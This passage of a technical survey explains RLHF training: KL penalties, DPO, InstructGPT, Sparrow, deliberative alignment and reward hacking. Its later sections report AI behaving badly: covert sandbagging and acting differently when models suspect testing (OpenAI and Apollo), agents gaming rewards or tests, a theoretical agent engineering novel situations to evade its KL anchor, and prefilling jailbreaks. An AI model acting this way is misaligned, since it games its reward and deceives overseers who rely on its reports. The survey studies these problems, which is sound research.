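Clipping compares the policy only with its latest predecessor, so it does not prevent slow drift. A token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of 20 updates ends up 38 times as likely. The KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The policy now maximizes

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

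and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

An early version came from Google Brain. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network to predict the next note in recorded melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. They did not trust the rules to describe good music completely, and earlier projects had let reinforcement learning overwrite what a network had learned from data. So they kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and gave each note *a* in context *s* the reward

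$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \ln p(a \mid s) - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

where *p* is the frozen copy and *c* controls how little the rules count.

The last term, −ln π, preserves the frozen network's variety. Suppose that network plays one note 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rules have no preference. If the reward included only ln *p*, the best policy would always play the more likely note. With −ln π added, the best policy keeps the 90-to-10 mixture. Listeners rated melodies from the network trained this way significantly more pleasing than those of the pretrained network. The same method produced a higher proportion of valid molecules when the network wrote chemical structures as strings of characters. Jaques applied the penalty to dialogue in 2019, the year OpenAI used it in its first experiments on language.

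DeepMind used a similar penalty in AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. A player has to build an economy and an army over thousands of actions before winning or losing, and random play almost never finds a workable plan. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, which placed it above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from those of this imitation-trained version. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, describes the human data as critical and reports that agents trained without it were far weaker.

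StarCraft is a contest between opponents, so the penalty mainly helped AlphaStar explore. The penalty had a different purpose in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centers and none can do well without cooperating. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

An agent that learns such a game only by playing against itself may settle on conventions that no human uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares this with language, since agents that invented their own way of talking would almost certainly not arrive at English. DORA, an earlier agent trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it played well with copies of itself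 and poorly with anyone else.

Starting DORA from a policy that copied human games improved its results against humanlike players, but training still pulled it away from human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues, at Meta, therefore kept the anchor in place throughout training. Each player in their agent's planning maximizes

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is player *i*'s expected reward, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is a policy trained to copy people. A large λ gives humanlike play and a small one gives play that pursues the reward. The planner draws λ from a range of values to represent different kinds of players, but the agent itself acts with a low λ. It therefore expects the others to play like humans while looking for the best reply to them.

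The agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, including experts. Every game had one bot and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 players who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a rating system like the one used in chess.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the best policy is

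$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

This takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. To see why it is best, solve the formula for *r* and substitute the answer into the objective. The objective becomes

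$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The Diplomacy planner's calculation converges to the same formula, with the policy that copies people as the reference and λ in place of β.

As an example, let the reference model give one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × *e*², or 0.74, against 0.9 for the first, so its share becomes 0.74/1.64, or 45%. Other settings give very different results:

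| β | Probability of the second answer | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

The best policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Calculating Z would require summing over every possible response, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate this solution. The formula describes the model that perfect training would produce, but a real run may stop well short of that or produce a different model.

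### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to use the formula without reinforcement learning. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term with Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

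$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the response people chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen response is 50%. If training doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the other's, then at β = 0.1 the gap is 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, and the prediction rises only to 53%. The prediction reaches 73% only when the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the other's has grown by a factor of *e*¹⁰, about 22,000.

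DPO removes the separate reward model, the critic and the generation of new responses during training. This leaves an ordinary supervised learning problem that needs less memory and is much easier to implement. DPO keeps the human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry assumption, the reference model and β.

The shortcut also drops the derivation's condition that the policy be the best one for some reward. Under that condition, a response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero. The DPO loss covers only the responses in the comparisons, so it doesn't enforce this. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. If people prefer the first answer to the second, RLHF produces a policy that always gives the first. DPO's loss is equally low for a policy that splits its responses between the first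 answer and the third, which was in none of the comparisons.

That example comes from Shusheng Xu and colleagues, who compared the methods in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). On a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as judge, PPO's responses won 42% of comparisons, tied 28% and lost 30%. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Hamish Ivison and colleagues also found PPO ahead, by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. They found that better preference data made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm.

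*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, compared GRPO with several versions of DPO on mathematics and instruction following. GRPO and the versions of DPO that regularly collect fresh responses from the policy performed about equally well, and all of them clearly beat DPO on a fixed dataset. PPO's advantage therefore probably comes from training the policy on its own current output, as one would expect from DAgger, rather than from the loss it uses.

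In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues conclude that getting the most from this stage of training seems to require reinforcement learning. Developers can combine it with other methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3, released in November 2025, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

### The penalty as a safeguard

Zheng and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can score reliably, and to stop the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering.

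Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley gave a more principled reason for the penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The reference model is a prior, a starting belief about what a good response looks like. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. In the example at β = 0.5, the prior odds are nine to one against the second answer, and the reward multiplies its odds by 7.4. Without a penalty, perfect training would always produce the highest-scoring response. On this view, the penalty is part of the goal, because a language model should give a range of reasonable responses.

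This interpretation explains what the penalty does, but the resulting model can still be unsafe. If the reward model scores flattery highly, that score counts as evidence for flattery, and if the reference model already flatters people, the penalty helps preserve that behavior.

The penalty for rare behavior is also small. A policy that always gives a response to which the reference model assigns probability *q* has a KL divergence of ln(1/*q*), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million response. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.69 units of reward, so a response that scores one unit above the alternatives more than makes up for it. By the formula for the best policy, the probability of that response would rise from one in a million to 99.8%. The penalty rules out only behavior to which the reference model assigns a probability of exactly zero, and language models rarely do that.

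In long tasks, averages can hide such a change. An agent might write 10,000 tokens, ten of which form a command that deletes a database. If the reference model would choose each of those ten 1% of the time, they add 46 to the total KL but less than 0.005 to the average per token.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell developed a deeper objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Even if the demonstrators would never behave unacceptably, the penalty only keeps the policy close to a model that predicts them. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a good predictor has to be uncertain, so it gives some probability to many kinds of behavior, including ones the demonstrators would have refused. It gives more probability to simple behaviors than to complicated ones. A capable agent can therefore wait for an unprecedented situation, or bring one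 about, and then pursue its reward in a simple way while incurring only a modest KL penalty.

They prove a version of this for an idealized Bayesian predictor. They acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes, but when they fine-tuned a language model, they found some evidence that the result matters in practice. Their alternative, which remains theoretical, would restrict the policy to actions it can be confident the demonstrator might take and have it ask for help when it is unsure.

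The agent experiments do little to answer the objection. In AlphaStar and Diplodocus the reward was winning, which is what the designers wanted, so the penalty didn't need to protect against a wrong reward. Jaques and colleagues used an incomplete reward, but the worst possible result was a dull melody. For language models, the evidence supports only the claim that the penalty delays the point at which optimization starts to exploit the reward model. The penalty also doesn't preserve all of a model's abilities. The models that Zheng and colleagues trained with a KL penalty lost some accuracy on a Chinese exam benchmark, and mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced the drop.

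### When developers weaken or drop it

Several developers have stopped using the penalty when they train models to reason on verifiable rewards. ByteDance left it out of its *DAPO* recipe (2025) because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral gave the same reason for omitting it from the training of its Magistral models in 2025, and added that running a reference model was not worth the compute. The Olmo 3 team also dropped it and reported neither over-optimization nor instability as a result.

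Zichen Liu and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, works the same way however far the policy has moved from the starting model. This removes one reason for penalizing that movement. The check may still fail to capture what the developer wants, since a policy can pass unit tests without solving the problem.

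In DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, different subjects benefited from different strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in mathematics a weak penalty or none could give better results. Methods that drop this penalty can still limit the size of each update. DAPO uses clipping, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* constrains the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy.

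### Signs of a badly set run

Zheng and colleagues studied failing runs with a language model of 7 billion parameters. With a basic version of PPO, the training loss settled and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. Other measurements did show the failure:

- Reward: a rising score with no improvement in blind comparisons means the policy is exploiting the reward model. In the failing runs, a small number of responses also came to have unusually high scores.
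- KL: divergence from the starting model climbed sharply when the policy collapsed. A KL near zero is not a bad sign in itself, because a run with a penalty improved the responses while staying very close to the starting model. If the reward also stays flat, β may be too high.
- Entropy: this measures how varied the policy's choices are, and it falls when the policy settles into a fixed pattern. Zheng and colleagues tracked perplexity, a related measure of how unpredictable the model finds its own text, and saw it drop.
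- Response length: the collapsed model gave longer answers to everything. Their Chinese reward model sometimes scored a long answer with invented facts above a shorter, accurate one.

Some of these changes have other causes. Reasoning models often write more as they learn to solve harder problems, so a developer should check whether the extra length comes with more correct answers. Liu and colleagues traced part of the growth in length under GRPO to its loss. The loss divides by response length, so it penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long.

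The clipping limit can cause entropy to fall. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2 percentage points in an update before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO therefore raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, which kept the model's answers more varied.

Of the remedies Zheng and colleagues tried, only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept training stable over long runs. Clipping the rewards worked for a while, but the same warning signs still built up, but more slowly. The entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings, so they recommended the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05. Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. Developers therefore have to tune the coefficient for their own model and reward scale. They can't do this from the reward curve, so they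 need people to compare samples from several points in the run with the starting model's responses.

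## Applying the procedure to language models

By 2019 OpenAI had a reward-learning method that worked on games and simulated robots, and a language model, GPT-2, that wrote fluent text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the two. For each prompt, a person chose the best of four responses from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices and used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy. Over the next three years, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed this experiment into a way of training assistants.

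### Style and summaries in 2019

In one pair of tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. Labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human choices for each style to the untuned one on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for description. Raising the number of choices to 20,000 made little difference. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to score highly on a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. In 77% of comparisons, labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier.

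Summarizing Reddit posts and news articles was harder. After 60,000 choices per task, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time with Reddit posts and 98% with news. Ziegler and colleagues call such models "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. The model began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". The untuned model skipped greetings too, so the tuned model may not have learned this from the reward model.

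Copying kept the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers preferred the copies to the human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the policy's copies. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the policy learned to copy partly because labelers rewarded copying itself.

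Agreement rates also suggest that the labelers judged responses differently from the researchers. Two people choosing at random among four responses would agree 25% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The paper's main text says they agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. An appendix instead gives those figures as the agreement between labelers, and lists researcher-labeler agreement as 44% on continuations and 38% on summaries. In both versions, the researchers agreed with the labelers less often than with each other.

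In one of the paper's runs, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The reversed reward trained the model to produce text that would get the lowest ratings. Because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing natural language instead of the gibberish that a reversed reward would normally produce. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

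### Better labels in 2020

Ziegler and colleagues had collected most of their labelers' choices between summaries while the policy trained, as Christiano and colleagues had done with games. This improved the summaries, which labelers preferred about two-thirds of the time to those of a model trained only on choices between the untuned policy's summaries. But it also meant that a careless labeler's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed, and that one bug could stop the whole system. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches, in which researchers collect choices, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then collect choices on the new policy's output.

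Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this advice. They also gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave each of them feedback on their work. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures look better than those from 2019 partly because two people choosing at random from a pair would agree half the time.

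The new models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved them. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate. The models trained with reinforcement learning wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gain, but after correcting for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. That model also summarized news articles well without any training on news.

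Stiennon and colleagues altered summaries to test what their reward models had learned. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labelers made small improvements to a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 63% for the model and 76% for people. Training a policy on this reward could therefore lead it to produce needlessly long answers.

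Part of the advantage over imitation may come from better data. The summaries that Reddit users wrote were often mediocre, while the human comparisons of summaries took thousands of hours of closely supervised work. Stiennon and colleagues say that they could not afford to collect an equal amount of good demonstrations.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. They trained GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, with about 40 contractors and with prompts that came mostly from users of OpenAI's own interface. The result, InstructGPT, used the full procedure:

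1. Contractors wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the data, but 16 passes gave responses that people liked better, much as in the Minecraft experiment.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses give 36. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these and served for all three sizes of policy.
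3. PPO trained each policy on about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size. Even the smallest version beat the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. The largest version beat GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. It beat the 175-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning alone 73% of the time. People who had not helped produce the training data had similar preferences. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

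InstructGPT's safety improvements over GPT-3 were uneven. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most versions of InstructGPT gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of social bias.

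Making a model better at following instructions also makes it better at following harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models. The researchers describe obedience to harmful requests as perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

Training also lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that a high one would tempt developers to skip the training. Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going at the same time. To the KL-penalized reward they added the term

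$$\gamma \times \text{average over pretraining texts } z \text{ of } \ln \pi(z)$$

where γ sets the weight of the old task. (This γ is not the discount factor.) The extra term reduced the losses on every dataset, though translation and two reading tests stayed below GPT-3's level. Raising the KL coefficient β instead lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. That makes sense, because the KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, and little in those responses would show that the model is forgetting French.

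### DeepMind's playroom

DeepMind meanwhile applied human feedback in a setting that combined a game-like world with language. In its Playhouse, a simulated 3D house, one player gives instructions or asks questions, and another follows or answers them. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to do this by copying people. Its developers expected learning from rewards to come later and to work better after imitation, because people soon lose patience with an agent that behaves at random.

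The next year, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added the rewards. They couldn't easily ask people to compare two attempts, because in free play no two conversations are alike. Instead, people watched a recording and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. The researchers collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives an estimate *U* of how well things are going, and the reward at each step is the change in it:

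$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is everything the agent has observed up to step *t*. If *U* rises from 1 to 3 when the agent picks up the right cup and falls back to 1 when it drops it, the rewards are +2 and −2. An agent that keeps picking up and dropping the cup therefore gains nothing, as long as the estimate really does return to where it was. The Atari agents that fell into "reward pits" had no such protection.

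The agent trained with both imitation and rewards succeeded in 89% of live sessions with people, about 93% of the human rate. It did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone, and the improvement was larger when the task was to move objects than when it was to answer questions. A third agent, trained on rewards that a program computed for six fixed tasks, did well on those tasks but badly with people. Abramson and colleagues warn that people tend to mark what is visible at the moment, so an agent could learn to avoid a necessary step that looks like a setback.

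### Sparrow's rules and Anthropic's assistant

When people judge which reply is better, they combine several standards. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) separated some of these standards in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow, their agent at DeepMind, was a 70-billion-parameter model that could search the web and show its evidence. It had 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In one task, people chose the best of several replies. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and reported whether they had succeeded.

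DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow using two kinds of reward model. One predicted which responses people would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. Their scores were put on the same scale and added together to give the reward for reinforcement learning. When people tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual claim, people judged its response plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

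The separation showed that training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more but also made Sparrow break its rules more often. Many of the people who gave preferences had never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without knowing it. Even the full system did no better on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these topics to protect the raters' well-being, and Sparrow could often find web pages that seemed to support a bad answer.

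Anthropic's assistant from the same year had a similar aim but no separate rules. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a single reward model on all the data. Glaese and colleagues report that people talked to the model and at each turn picked the better of two replies, or the worse one when they were looking for harmful behavior. Anthropic used context distillation instead of written demonstrations. It put a description of good behavior in the prompt, then trained the model to respond the same way without the description.

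Bai and colleagues updated the reward model and policy about once a week with new feedback. They report that training improved performance on almost all of their language tests, whereas InstructGPT had lost performance on some tests and needed a fix. They also found that the reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

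### What changed between games and text

The core of the 2017 method survived, but most of what surrounds it is different:

| | Games and robots, 2017–2018 | Language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights, or a few copied games | A pretrained model, usually fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| What people judge | Two clips of one or two seconds | Two to nine complete responses to the same prompt |
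| Reward | At every step | Once, at the end of the response |
| Collecting judgments | During training | In batches between training runs |
| Choosing what to compare | By disagreement between reward models, later at random | Samples from current and earlier models, plus deliberate attacks |
| Limit on drift | None from a fixed model | KL penalty, sometimes with extra pretraining |

Pretraining probably made the largest difference, because it gave people readable attempts to compare from the start. Text also made comparison easier, because a developer can give a model exactly the same prompt twice but cannot easily return a robot or a free conversation in a playroom to the same starting point.

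When people score a complete response, they don't have to identify which word was at fault. That works for a summary of 48 tokens but becomes wasteful when a model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Abramson and colleagues kept a reward at every step because their sessions lasted five minutes.

The reward-model formulas given by Stiennon and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues omit two refinements from 2017: the group of three reward models and the assumption that 10% of answers are random. Choosing comparisons by the reward models' disagreement had given mixed results in games, so there was little reason to keep it. The people who tried to make Sparrow break its rules served the same purpose, because they found cases that random sampling would seldom produce.

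### Fine-tuning with and without reinforcement learning

Developers could stop after supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler and cheaper than adding reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning makes a model safer depends largely on what the reward measures. In Ouyang and colleagues' toxicity tests, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but people liked its text least and thought it followed least well from the prompt. The researchers suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate replies.

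Sparrow gives a better comparison because people measured both the quality of its replies and how often they broke the rules. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each made the model break fewer rules than prompting did. The best results on both measures came from reinforcement learning combined with picking the highest-scoring of eight candidate replies. Sparrow's reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so its results partly reflect fine-tuning too.

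Work on other tasks supports the idea that reinforcement learning carries over better to new situations. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual finding, but says reinforcement learning needs more resources and is less stable. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate streets using compass directions, then tested them using "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. However, they also had to start reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned model, and a program can check navigation answers more easily than it can score whether a refusal was appropriate.

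Recent safety studies show how much fine-tuning depends on its examples. *Beyond SFT* (2025) tested several sets of safety demonstrations on reasoning models. Only one, STAR-1, improved safety consistently across types of harm. The others helped a little or made matters worse, and the gains often came with weaker reasoning. STAR-1 also helped a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 more than it helped IBM's Granite, which the paper attributes to the examples being closer to what DeepSeek's models write. This is another example of distribution shift, and an argument for training on the model's own output, which both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation do.

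Better demonstrations may remove some of the weakness. Developers often train a model to open its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal, and this training can change little beyond the first few words. In a prefilling attack, the attacker exploits this by writing the opening of the reply, such as "Sure, here is how", for the model to continue. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to play a defined safe role in many scenarios. This made them much more resistant to prefilling than standard fine-tuning did, and less likely to refuse harmless questions. Because the reported comparison is with standard fine-tuning, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning has become unnecessary.

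OpenAI ran perhaps the most informative comparison while developing deliberative alignment, its method of training models to reason about written safety rules. It trained versions of its o1-mini model with safety data in fine-tuning only, in reinforcement learning only, in both or in neither. Using both worked best on disallowed requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), and either stage alone gave intermediate results. In OpenAI's account, fine-tuning gives the model a habit of reasoning about safety, and reinforcement learning teaches it to use that reasoning well. The evidence favors using both stages, but most of these studies change the amount or kind of data along with the algorithm, so they don't isolate the algorithm's effect.

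### Training practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Zeng and colleagues still present demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning as the standard sequence. The labs' own reports describe the same sequence with more stages and more kinds of judge.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 made verifiable rewards widely known. An experimental version, R1-Zero, skipped demonstrations and learned from programs that checked its answers and their format. Its accuracy on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but it mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used a longer sequence:

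1. Fine-tune the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. Use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
3. Collect the resulting model's good solutions, add examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tune again on about 800,000 examples.
4. Use reinforcement learning once more, with programs judging mathematics and code, and reward models judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

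Like AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero used no human examples, and it succeeded for a similar reason, because a program could check its results. In the last stage of R1's training, the helpfulness score covered only the final answer, while the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning.

Most requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers increasingly give a language model a list of written criteria and have it grade the response. According to its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek used programmed rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For all other tasks, it used a grading model with separate criteria for each prompt. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, graded its own responses against written criteria, and Moonshot kept training it to grade using tasks with known answers.

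Safety training moved in this direction earlier. Sparrow's rule model still learned from people's reports of violations. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI instead had a language model check whether short statements about a response were true, such as that a refusal contained an apology or sounded judgmental. They added the weighted results to an ordinary reward for helpfulness. Their method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of refusing and complying when appropriate, compared with 91.7 for human feedback. Developers can also change such criteria without paying people to relabel everything. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and says Claude uses it to help produce training data.

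Deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, puts the rules into the model's own reasoning:

1. A reasoning model without safety training receives a prompt together with the relevant rules. It works out how the rules apply, then answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results and keeps the good ones.
3. The model learns to reproduce this reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone, with the rules removed.
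4. In reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the rules. It doesn't see the reasoning, so that training puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good.

The third step trains a model on examples whose author could see something the model cannot, which is the situation Ortega and his coauthors warned about. It is less dangerous here because the rules are the same in every example, so the model can learn them, whereas test results differ from patient to patient.

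Guan and colleagues reported that the method made OpenAI's o1 better at resisting jailbreaks while it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI used deliberative alignment again for the open models it released in August 2025. For GPT-5, released the same month, it changed how it rewarded answers. The earlier approach sorted requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The new one, which OpenAI calls safe completion, multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. An answer with a safety score of zero therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can get more than a bare refusal.

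In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported using deliberative alignment to reduce covert rule-breaking, such as secretly doing a task badly. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that belief and more common when they weakened it, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

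## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the designers did not want. A policy can exploit a hand-written reward function, a reward model trained on human comparisons, or a set of software tests. Researchers first studied the problem in games, where they could measure both the reward and the result they wanted. Developers of language models can seldom measure the result they want, which makes reward hacking harder to notice.

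### A boat that never finished the race

In the racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal set of racing tests, assuming the score would reflect how well an agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI's agent instead learned to turn in a large circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

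DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling in CoastRunners to a fault in reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent on the way to a goal and not only at the end. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", like the reward that Abramson and colleagues gave their playroom agent. The boat would have gained nothing by circling under a potential-based reward, but it gained points in CoastRunners because the targets reappear and can be hit again.

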